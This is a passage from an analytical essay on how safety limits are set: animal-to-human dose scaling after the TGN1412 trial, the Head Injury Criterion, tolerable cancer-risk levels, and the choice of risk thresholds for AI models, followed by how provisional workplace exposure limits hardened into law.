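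The same panel's work on three flavourings related to isopulegol shows how much can depend on the choice of a similar substance. In 2009 the panel followed the UN committee in assessing them together with pulegone, a chemical with a similar name and structure. Then an American government study in 2011 indicated that pulegone may cause bladder cancer in female rats. By 2017 the panel had stopped using pulegone as a comparison, reasoning that the three flavourings lack a reactive group of bonds found in pulegone and that there was no convincing evidence that the body converts one into the other. The manufacturers had by then tested isopulegol itself for genetic damage, and the panel found that the results supported its reasoning. This makes it less likely that the panel dropped the analogy only because it had become inconvenient. A 90-day feeding study of isopulegol also gave the panel a NOAEL,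 and it found no safety concern for any of the three at the intakes it estimated from production figures. But for two of them, a second estimate, based on the amounts that manufacturers normally add to food, exceeded the threshold of toxicological concern, so the panel asked for better intake data before it would finish the evaluation.

### A drug that monkeys tolerated

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and activated the cells without the signal they normally also need from a second receptor. TeGenero hoped the antibody would mainly multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system.

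TeGenero tested the drug on macaques because it bound to macaque CD28 about as strongly as to the human receptor. The monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight once a week for four weeks (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*). Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* reconstructs how the company then set the first human dose. Adjusting for body size gave a human equivalent of 16 milligrams per kilogram. American guidance called for a safety margin of at least 10, which would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 milligrams per kilogram. TeGenero chose 0.1, which was 1/160 of the human equivalent and 1/500 of the dose the monkeys had tolerated. The limit for a food additive need only be 1/100 of the animal dose.

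On 13 March 2006, at a private trials unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later treated them, reports that all six men given the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes, with symptoms that included headache, muscle pain and nausea. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. Within 16 hours the six men were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal clotting throughout the body. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of these was left with patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

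The staff had started the infusions ten minutes apart, so the eighth began 70 minutes after the first. The earliest headaches came 50 minutes after a dose. According to Attarwala, the first volunteer was already reacting when the last received his infusion.

Investigators found no contamination or formulation error. An expert group appointed by the British government concluded that TeGenero's studies had met the regulations but had failed to predict a safe dose, as ScienceBusiness reported in *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*.

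*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that macaque T cells did not produce the calcium signal that follows activation in human T cells, although the monkeys had looked like an excellent choice. The part of CD28 outside the cell, where the antibody attaches, was identical to the human version in the 25 macaques sequenced, and the antibody bound to the T cells of both species to a similar degree.

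The likely explanation is that humans and macaques differ in which cells carry the drug's target receptor, CD28. Most of the cytokines came from effector memory T cells, which develop after earlier infections. These cells keep their CD28 in humans but lose it as they mature in macaques, according to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*. The drug therefore had nothing to bind to on these cells in the monkeys. Pallardy and Hünig (2010) summarise this in the subtitle of *Primate testing of TGN1412* as "right target, wrong cell". This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land* (2024) argues that researchers have underestimated the role of the antibody's tail, which binds to receptors on other cells.

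TeGenero had also tested the drug on human blood cells in solution and seen no dangerous reaction, but the cells were not in the right state. Langenhorst, Tabares and colleagues (2018) explain in *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* that T cells respond to the drug only after recent contact with other cells, which they have in the body's tissues but not in circulating blood. Scientists at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control eventually reproduced the reaction by fixing the antibody to a surface, and Stebbings (2015) reports in *Severity of the TGN1412 trial disaster cytokine storm correlated with IL-2 release* that this test would have predicted what happened to the volunteers.

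The monkey dose was also a poor starting point for the scale. In a 70-kilogram man, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram is 7 milligrams of antibody in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma. Sims calculates that this gave roughly 20 antibody molecules for every CD28 receptor on the T cells in the blood, enough to occupy about 90% of them. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports a later laboratory measurement of 45 to 80%. Either figure is high for a drug that switches cells on. Langenhorst and colleagues report that, in cultures of human cells, the concentrations reached in the trial produced the maximum release of inflammatory cytokines.

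After the trial, regulators promoted a different starting point, the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). This is the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people, good or bad, and researchers estimate it largely from how the drug binds to human receptors and acts on human cells. For TGN1412, Sims gets about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram by allowing the drug to occupy 10% of the receptors, and about 0.003 from an experiment with the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had made the drug. *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines* (Breckenridge, 2006), a presentation from the British medicines regulator, gives 0.005. By these estimates, the volunteers received 20 to 100 times the MABEL. To get from the monkeys' 50 milligrams per kilogram to 0.001, TeGenero would have needed a safety factor of 50,000, and there was no basis in the NOAEL for choosing one that large.

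The data also contained a weaker hint. Breckenridge lists a no-effect level, the highest dose with no effect of any kind, of 0.3 milligrams per kilogram, only three times the volunteers' dose. A NOAEL leaves out effects that toxicologists do not regard as harmful, and activating T cells was this drug's intended effect.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which revised a 2007 guideline, still lets developers relate the first human dose to the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). They may also use the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) or the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect. The choice depends on how uncertain they are about the drug's target and about whether the animal findings apply to people. For healthy volunteers, exposure should normally stay below the pharmacologically active level. The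 agency also cautions that a drug may affect people and animals differently even when the human and animal versions of its target closely match.

The new approach has since been tested on the same drug. Researchers gave people the antibody, renamed TAB08, at doses of about 0.0001 to 0.007 milligrams per kilogram, between a thousandth and a fourteenth of the 2006 dose. Langenhorst and colleagues report no adverse effects. All three MABEL estimates fall within that range, which is encouraging, though it is evidence about only one drug. Sims stresses that no simple algorithm gives the MABEL, and that a trial must eventually reach active doses, however low it starts.

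A good animal model can still fail if the study is too short. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B that killed five people in a trial after animals had tolerated doses a hundred times as high. The first patient fell ill suddenly in the thirteenth week. When researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks infected with a hepatitis virus, the animals did well for eight weeks and began to sicken in the twelfth. The woodchuck was a reasonable stand-in in this case, but the earlier studies were too short (premise 2).

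### Crash dummies and the Head Injury Criterion

A crash dummy has no brain to injure. Engineers measure how its head accelerates and convert the result into a predicted injury, usually with the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = the maximum, over all choices of *t*₁ and *t*₂, of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × [ (1/(*t*₂ − *t*₁)) ∫ *a*(*t*) d*t* ]^2.5, with the integral running from *t*₁ to *t*₂

Here *a*(*t*) is the acceleration of the head's centre of gravity in multiples of gravity (g), and time is in seconds. The square bracket contains the average acceleration between *t*₁ and *t*₂. A computer tries every interval up to a set length and keeps the highest result. For an average-sized man, *A biomechanical study of neck strength and impact dynamics* gives limits of 700 for intervals of up to 15 milliseconds and 1,000 for intervals of up to 36 milliseconds.

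Suppose a dummy's head undergoes a constant 80 g for 15 milliseconds. Then HIC = 0.015 × 80^2.5 = 0.015 × 57,243, or about 859, and the car fails the limit of 700. The car would pass if the same acceleration lasted half as long, giving an HIC of about 429, or if the acceleration were just under 74 g for the full 15 milliseconds. HIC rises in proportion to duration (up to the longest interval allowed), but doubling the acceleration multiplies it by almost six.

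The idea that head injury depends on both how strong a force is and how long it lasts goes back to animal experiments at Wayne State University in the 1950s. Researchers blew air onto the exposed membrane around animals' brains and found that the animals could withstand high pressure if it was very brief, while lower pressure injured them if it lasted longer (*Towards clinical management of traumatic brain injury*). The Wayne State Tolerance Curve relates the size and duration of the head's acceleration to the onset of concussion. According to *Assessment System for Child Head Injury from Falls*, Gadd turned the curve into a severity index in 1966, and Versace modified that index into the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) in 1971. Experiments on human cadavers supplied much of the remaining evidence.

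Some helmet standards still use peak acceleration alone. *When Physics Meets Biology* lists limits of 400 g in the American federal standard for motorcycle helmets, 275 g in a stricter private standard, and 150 to 175 g for US Army aircrew. Such limits treat a one-millisecond impact the same as a ten-millisecond impact with the same peak, which is the problem HIC was meant to solve.

Cadavers are good models for skull fractures because bone breaks in much the same way in a dead body as in a living one. *Reconstructing Real-World Vehicle Side-Impact Accidents to Computationally Investigate Far-Side Occupant Injury Risk* (2026) describes HIC as closely associated with skull fractures and bruising of the brain. But cadaver tests cannot show symptoms of concussion such as loss of consciousness or memory. One study of athletes found concussions at an HIC of about 250, far below the limit of 700.

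Researchers have also compared HIC with real accidents. *The Head AIS 4+ Injury Thresholds for the Elderly Vulnerable Road User* reconstructed collisions involving older road users and estimated that half would suffer a severe head injury at an HIC of 1,082, compared with 1,440 on an earlier curve from the American road-safety regulator. The scale therefore works for older people, but with a threshold about a quarter lower.

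A driver could still be hurt in a car that passes the test. On one estimate, an HIC of 1,000 over the longer interval gives the average adult an 18% chance of a severe head injury and a 55% chance of a serious one. Whether those risks are acceptable falls under premise 4.

A more basic weakness is that HIC leaves out rotation. When the head twists suddenly, the brain lags behind the skull, and the resulting shear can tear its tissue. Researchers had proposed this mechanism by the 1940s, before the Wayne State experiments. But the formula includes only the linear acceleration of the head's centre of gravity. If a dummy's head only spun about that point, *a*(*t*) and therefore HIC would be zero, however violent the spin. Real crashes combine both kinds of motion, so HIC often gives some warning, but two crashes with the same HIC can do very different damage to the brain.

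Replacements for HIC include Newman's GAMBIT model, which combines linear and rotational acceleration, and the Brain Injury Criterion, which uses the speed of the head's rotation about three axes. In 2024, *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury* still described rotation-based criteria as limited to research, while safety standards had used linear acceleration for many years. Cutting the HIC limit from 700 to 350 would make manufacturers soften direct blows to the head, but a head that rotated without linear acceleration would still score zero.

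## Choosing how much risk to tolerate

Regulators who divide a NOAEL by 100 seldom have to say how many people they are willing to harm, because the resulting limit is supposed to harm nobody. But they assume that many carcinogens have no harmless dose. On that assumption, any limit above zero allows some cancers, and somebody has to decide how many are acceptable (premise 4).

### Substances with no harmless dose

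For these substances, regulators usually use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The reasoning is that one damaged stretch of DNA may be enough to start a tumour, so a smaller dose makes a tumour less likely but doesn't rule it out. Radiation authorities have used the same model since the 1950s.

Suppose a chemical causes tumours in rats, and the BMDL (the cautious version of the benchmark dose) is 10 milligrams per kilogram per day for tumours in an additional 10% of animals. The assessor draws a straight line from that point down to zero dose and zero added risk:

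added risk per milligram = 0.10 / 10 = 0.01

dose for a risk of one in a million = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram per day

Dividing the BMDL by the customary 100 would have given 0.1 milligrams, a thousand times as much. The limit now depends directly on the tolerable risk level:

| Added lifetime risk of cancer | Daily limit (mg per kg) | Equivalent to dividing the BMDL by |
|---|---|---|
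| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000001 | 10 million |

Every row uses the same rat data. If all 340 million Americans took in the chemical at the one-in-a-million dose throughout their lives, the straight line predicts about 340 cancers, or four or five a year. At the one-in-10,000 dose, it predicts 34,000, or roughly 450 a year.

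No laboratory could check these predictions, because ruling out a risk of one in a million would take about three million animals, all free of tumours. The predictions are also meant to err on the high side. If the body repairs small amounts of DNA damage, the true risk at low doses is smaller than predicted and could be zero.

### Where one in a million came from

The most famous tolerable risk level in chemical regulation was first used to decide how sensitive a laboratory test had to be. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney clause, which barred the FDA from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The version for drugs given to farm animals made an exception for a cancer-causing drug if an FDA-approved method found no residue of it in the meat, milk or eggs.

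Chemists can never show that a residue is absent, only that there is less of it than their method can detect. Cooper (1985), the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, describes the resulting problem for the agency in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*. Demanding proof of total absence would make the exception unusable, but with a crude method almost any drug would pass. The FDA decided that a method had to be able to detect any residue that carried more than a trivial risk of cancer, so it needed a figure for "trivial".

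In 1959, traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries caused a scare just before Thanksgiving, and the government wanted to know how many laboratory animals it would take to establish that a substance was safe. Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute had to define "safe" before they could answer. In a 1961 article, they assumed, for the purposes of discussion, that it meant a cancer risk of one in 100 million. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that when Mantel was asked how they had chosen that figure, he said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

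In 1973 the FDA proposed an acceptable cancer risk of one in 100 million for animal drug residues, and in 1977 it changed the figure to one in a million. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* attributes the new figure to public comments. Kelly describes the 1977 document as the final rule, but Cooper reports that the agency published another version in 1979 and was still revising its proposal in October 1985.

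The agency came to tolerate a hundred times the risk, but by 1979 it had also changed how it calculated that risk. Mantel and Bryan had used a curve on which risk falls faster than dose (every tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation down the normal distribution). For the chemical with a BMDL of 10, their curve and a tolerable risk of one in 100 million give a limit of about 0.0005 milligrams. The straight line and one in a million give 0.0001, about five times as strict. A tolerable risk level therefore means little without the method used to estimate the risk.

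Regulators soon used the figure in other decisions. In 1980 the FDA considered a popular hair dye coloured with lead acetate, which had caused cancer in animals that ate it. A manufacturer's study found that each application put about half a microgram of lead into the blood, compared with at least 35 micrograms already there. The agency estimated a lifetime cancer risk well below one in a million and approved the dye. In 1982 it announced a similar approach to additives containing traces of a cancer-causing impurity.

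The EPA adopted a range of acceptable risk and, according to the National Academies, has repeatedly refused to name a single level that would apply everywhere. After losing a court case over air pollution in 1987, it decided that a lifetime risk of one in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, and that as many people as possible should face no more than one in a million. For toxic waste sites, its 1986 manual gave a range from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million, and a 1990 rule raised the lower end to one in a million.

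Their review also shows how far apart other decisions were:

| Exposure | Added lifetime cancer risk the agency accepted |
|---|---|
| Residues of cancer-causing animal drugs (FDA) | 1 in a million |
| Chemicals in drinking water (World Health Organization) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Industrial chemicals called PCBs in fish (FDA) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Benzene at work (Occupational Safety and Health Administration) | 5 to 16 in 1,000 |
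| Acrylonitrile at work (same agency) | 39 in 1,000 |

There are reasons for some of these differences. The FDA accepted more risk from PCBs because they were everywhere and fish is a good source of protein. Workplace regulators argue that workers get a wage in return for the risk, and that industry often can't reduce exposure further with the technology it has. They also compare the risk of cancer with other dangers of work. In 1984, the average American employee of a company with at least 11 workers had a 2.9 in 1,000 chance of dying on the job over a 45-year career.

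Even so, the regulation of acrylonitrile as a whole is hard to defend. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban plastic soda bottles because the chemical might seep into the drink in amounts too small to detect. Meanwhile, factory workers could breathe it at levels that regulators estimated would give about one in 26 of them cancer. The FDA was also not allowed to consider that plastic bottles injure fewer people than glass ones.

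### Whether the number is arbitrary

Kelly, a toxicologist, called federal agencies, environmental groups and former officials to ask where the one-in-a-million standard for acceptable risk came from. None could document its origin, though one official guessed that it was the chance of being struck by lightning. The FDA had asked for public comment on the figure and received two replies. Kelly concludes that it is arbitrary and has no scientific, social or economic basis.

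Kelly also argues that later regulators misread it. The FDA meant it as a level of "essentially zero" risk, below which it would not inquire further, and said it was not defining an acceptable amount of residue. Agencies then made that level a target for cleaning up waste sites, at a cost of billions of dollars. She compares this to setting a highway speed limit of one mile per hour because slower speeds are hard to tell from standing still.

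The regulators' defence is partly practical. Cooper points out that the FDA had a legal duty to make the exception usable, so it had to choose a threshold. Kelly quotes an EPA lawyer who helped draft the 1990 rule and argued that a range lets the agency allow for different sites, dangers and cleanup methods. With a single strict figure, the agency would reject many methods before comparing their other merits.

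Kelly is right about the history, but a tolerable risk level would be a choice even if it had a more respectable origin. No experiment could have shown that Mantel and Bryan's level of one in 100 million was correct. They could have given reasons for it, such as the cost of reducing the risk further or the risks people already accept, but the early documents apparently contained few.

Her complaint about waste sites is stronger, because it concerns a number used outside the conditions it was set for (premise 5). But it doesn't describe American regulation as a whole. A 1988 study by Travis and Hattemer-Frey, which the National Academies cite, found that 70% of cancer-causing chemicals still carried a lifetime risk above one in a million after regulation, and 30% carried one above one in 10,000. Regulators often mentioned one in a million but then allowed higher risks.

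### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators took their best-known figure from accident records. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. When regulators derived this figure, serious accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That made one such accident per 10 million hours, and regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

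(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was a guess. An aircraft with 1,000 such possible failures, each just within the limit, would have an accident every million hours on average. "No worse than before" is also a judgement about acceptable harm, and someone could reasonably have demanded better. But regulators can check the overall result against actual accidents. Nobody can check a one-in-a-million cancer risk this way, because about a third of Americans develop cancer at some point, and an additional 340 cases would be too few to detect among more than 100 million.

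These figures are also in different units. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 for each year a plant runs as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Over 75 years, a risk of one in a million a year adds up to about one in 13,000. The nuclear threshold is therefore about 75 times as high as the FDA's lifetime threshold, although both are called "one in a million".

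### Separating the estimate from the decision

By the early 1980s, American agencies were publishing very different risk estimates from the same studies, and both industry and campaigners were suing them. Congress and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. Its 1983 report, known as the Red Book after its cover, recommended that agencies keep risk assessment separate from risk management. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes the report and its influence.

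Risk assessment means estimating how large a risk is. The Red Book divided it into four stages: identifying the hazard, working out how harm changes with dose, estimating exposure, and combining these into a description of the risk. Risk management means deciding what to do about the risk. For the rat chemical, toxicologists would supply the straight line and officials would choose the row of the table. The committee feared that if agencies mixed the two, assessors would adjust their estimates to suit a policy, and officials would present political choices as scientific findings.

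Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, objected to the whole approach, calling it "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". He thought it meant claiming precision about things that cannot be made precise. In his view, agencies could go on refining their estimates while people suffered from harms already obvious to them, and the political fight continued, but in technical language that fewer people could follow.

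The table supports part of his objection. Using the straight line instead of dividing by 100 lowers the limit a thousandfold, as much as lowering the tolerated risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Yet choosing the line counts as assessment, while choosing the tolerated risk counts as management. The Red Book committee recognised that assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and asked them to state these openly. Outsiders can then argue about the assumptions, but a scientist's default can still determine most of the outcome.

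Radiation is the current example. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon the linear model. The petitioners had argued that low doses are harmless or even beneficial. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission, in Executive Order 14300, to reconsider the model and the related principle of keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable. The commission has until November 2026 to adopt "determinate radiation limits", meaning limits that assume a safe dose. The order was one of four intended to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, and according to the essay it cited no new evidence about radiation.

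Scientists can reasonably doubt the linear model at low doses, where direct evidence is hard to get. But in the order, the government did what the Red Book committee had warned against. It told the regulator to revisit the estimate of the risk, when it could have argued that more nuclear power is worth a slightly higher risk of cancer. Elected officials are there to make that kind of decision. The EPA has taken a similar step with chemicals. Its deputy administrator told staff to stop using the scientific programme that had assessed the dangers of chemicals for nearly forty years, and moved that work to the agency's policy offices.

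### Tolerable risk levels for AI

AI developers also have to decide what they mean by "safe" before they can use a test result to judge whether a model is safe. Koessler and colleagues want companies to choose a tolerable level of risk first. A company with only a capability threshold has still accepted some level of risk, but outsiders can't see what that level is, and the company may not know either. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI models but not determine them.

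Published proposals tend to leave the numbers blank. The template that limits any rise in cybercrime to Y percentage points has no recommended value for Y. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models illustrates an acceptable risk estimate with "X-Y%" and also permits words such as "moderate" or "critical". The headline claims in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are also expressed in words. The company rates expected harm from known misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as "low", and severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely".

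In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds and for caution where data are scarce. They don't say what probability of disaster is acceptable, but they suggest a way to handle uncertain measurements. Suppose a company tolerates an increase of 10 percentage points in people's success at a dangerous task, and a trial finds an increase of 5 points with a confidence interval from −2 to 12. The average is within the limit, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues treat an interval that reaches the threshold as a reason to run a larger trial. Toxicologists take the same precaution when they use the BMDL, the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose.

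What specialists think of all this is known mainly from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Their average answers on risk thresholds included these:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| A company that exceeds a risk threshold should examine the system further before release | 1.49 |
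| Companies may play down risks to stay below the threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable risk estimates makes thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Expert opinion should help set them | 0.63 |
| Thresholds from other dangerous industries should help set them | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis should help set them | 0.59 |
| Exceeding a threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
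| The risks people accept in everyday activities should help set them | −0.02 |

The experts supported using risk thresholds as a reason to examine a model more closely, and were evenly balanced on whether a threshold should ever be decisive. No method for choosing the threshold got more than mild support. The experts were also inconsistent, mildly favouring thresholds borrowed from other industries but agreeing somewhat more strongly (0.82) that such thresholds may not suit AI.

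Participants agreed more about who should choose. Letting AI companies set thresholds alone had the lowest average score in the survey (−1.43), and letting governments do so alone also scored below zero. Panels that include companies, governments, academics and affected people scored 1.08. Participants from private companies were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others favoured it (0.70).

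Most of the people invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, so the averages don't represent AI researchers in general. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are suitable, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A company that estimates risk has to choose between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total chance and severity of harm. Marginal risk is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, such as a world in which would-be attackers have only search engines. The one-in-a-million figure for cancer is a marginal risk, because it is the amount a chemical adds to people's existing chance of about one in three.

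One reason to judge models by marginal risk is that companies can estimate it by comparing people who have a model with people who lack it, whereas the total risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate. Another is that it makes little sense to ban a model for giving out information that is already in libraries. The Frontier Model Forum treats heightened marginal risk as one reason for a company's safety policy to cover a danger.

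Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but want companies to state the increase in absolute terms. The same 5% increase would mean an enormous number of extra deaths from heart attacks but less than one extra death from sharks in a typical year.

The difficulty with marginal risk is choosing the baseline, which can change the result completely. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. AI companies have been inconsistent about which one they use.

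Suppose a company will release any model that raises the risk of some attack by less than 10%, and each new model raises it by 5% over the one before. If the company compares each model with the previous one, every model passes, and after fifteen releases the risk has more than doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). If it compares each model with a fixed starting point, the second model fails because the total increase is 10.25%.

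The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares repeated small increases in risk to slowly heating the water around a frog. It recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk and judge each increase against it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same concern about policies based only on whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack. Raman and colleagues are most worried about published weights, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies.

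Some companies go further and compare themselves with their competitors. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promises to do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the rival.

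Such clauses seem reasonable because, if anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, locking down another may lose a careful company customers without protecting anybody. Williams and colleagues reply that the company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, which companies struggle to establish even for their own models. More users can also mean more harm, particularly from accidents such as bad medical advice. An attacker may also be able to combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

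They add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. That standard becomes stricter as transport gets safer, whereas a standard set by the least careful AI company becomes looser as that company takes more risk.

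Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each can justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

Anthropic has moved towards such comparisons. Its 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments, and the October 2024 version broadened the clause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that in February 2026 the company announced it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses both overall and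 marginal risk. If the company does this well, outsiders will be able to see overall risk rising even when each release adds little to it.

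## How provisional limits become fixed standards

People who set safety limits often expect to replace them. A committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace health specialists, has published limits for chemicals in factory air since 1946 and reviews them every year. In 1971 the US government turned the 1968 list into law, and most of those limits are still in force. This is a problem for premise 5, that people use a limit under the conditions it was set for.

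### The hygienists' list

ACGIH's threshold limit values are concentrations that nearly all workers should be able to breathe day after day without harm, usually averaged over a working day of seven or eight hours. The booklet listing them cost 50 cents, and a separate book with the reasons for each number cost $4.50.

ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for 1967* (1967) opens with several pages of conditions. Only trained people should apply the values, and nobody should treat them as fine lines between safe and dangerous air. They are not meant for judging air pollution in towns, for continuous exposure, or for countries with different working conditions. ACGIH also recommended against putting the values into legislation, but asked any legislators who did so to preserve the intent of these conditions and keep the list current.

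The Department of Labor first applied the 1968 values to companies with federal contracts. Then Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and gave it two years to adopt existing federal standards without a hearing or public comment. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 400 of the contractors' limits and added about 25 from another standards body, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). Congress wanted quick protection against the worst dangers and expected OSHA to keep improving the limits.

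In August 1971 the department reissued the regulation to make it clearer. The new version had tables of numbers and no longer referred to any ACGIH publication, according to *Senco Products, Inc*, a decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA penalties. An employer could now look up the legal limit for a chemical without learning that the hygienists had attached conditions to it.

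### Industry's influence on the numbers

When ACGIH drew up the list, companies held most of the information about what chemicals did to workers, and government hygienists had little power to demand it. Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the ACGIH committee, called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic".

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed the published reasons for just under 600 limits. They judged that unpublished company information had been important for 104 limits and the only basis for 15. They could find written copies of far less than half of this information, and Stokinger told them that some of it had come by telephone. From 1970, Dow and DuPont employees worked with the committee and took the lead in documenting limits for some of their own companies' products. Hervey Elkins, a state official on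 the committee, complained when he retired in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the ones their own plants used.

Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, shows the danger. Its limit was 500 parts per million (ppm). *Vinyl Chloride* reports that in 1959 the Dow toxicologist V. K. Rowe told a counterpart at B.F. Goodrich, another manufacturer, that he expected this concentration to cause "rather appreciable injury" over an extended period of normal working weeks, and asked him to keep this opinion confidential. Rowe became Dow's liaison to the ACGIH committee in 1970, and a year later the committee assigned the vinyl chloride documentation to his colleague Theodore Torkelson. The public learned that the chemical was dangerous in 1974, after three workers at a Goodrich plant had died. By 1988 ACGIH had cut its limit to 5 ppm.

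Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked the limits against the human studies that ACGIH had cited. Among people exposed at or below the limit, 17% had suffered some adverse effect in the studies behind the 1976 list, and 14% in those behind the 1986 list. The limits also tended to be close to the concentrations measured in the studies. Roach and Rappaport concluded that many limits reflected what industry seemed able to achieve at the time.

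Their percentages call for caution because they combine sore throats with lung disease, and many of the groups had only about ten people. The match between limits and measured concentrations isn't conclusive either, because it could appear even if the committee cared only about health. The committee would give a very poisonous chemical a low limit, and researchers would study that chemical at low concentrations. The 1976 data provide stronger evidence, since people exposed to several times the limit were no more likely to be affected than people exposed below it. If the limits had been good estimates of where harm begins, effects should have become more common above them. The 1986 data showed this relationship, but only weakly.

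### Uses the hygienists had warned against

Despite the warning about other countries, governments abroad copied the list too. West Germany adopted it in 1955, and the British, Japanese and Swedish lists were also based on it. A regulator who found the same number in all four countries might have taken it as independent confirmation, even though it came from one committee's opinion. When German authorities later reviewed the evidence for their own list, they found that fewer than 10% of the limits had enough support from animal tests and workplace experience.

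American states and cities used the values to control air pollution, a use the booklet had also ruled out. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to hand responsibility for many toxic air pollutants to the states, which often lacked the expertise to assess them. *The Role of Threshold Limit Values in U.S. Air Pollution Policy* (Robinson and Paxman, 1992) describes how officials converted the workplace limits. Officials usually divided a limit by 4.2 to adjust from a 40-hour working week to exposure for all 168 hours of the week, then divided by a further safety factor to protect children, old people and the sick.

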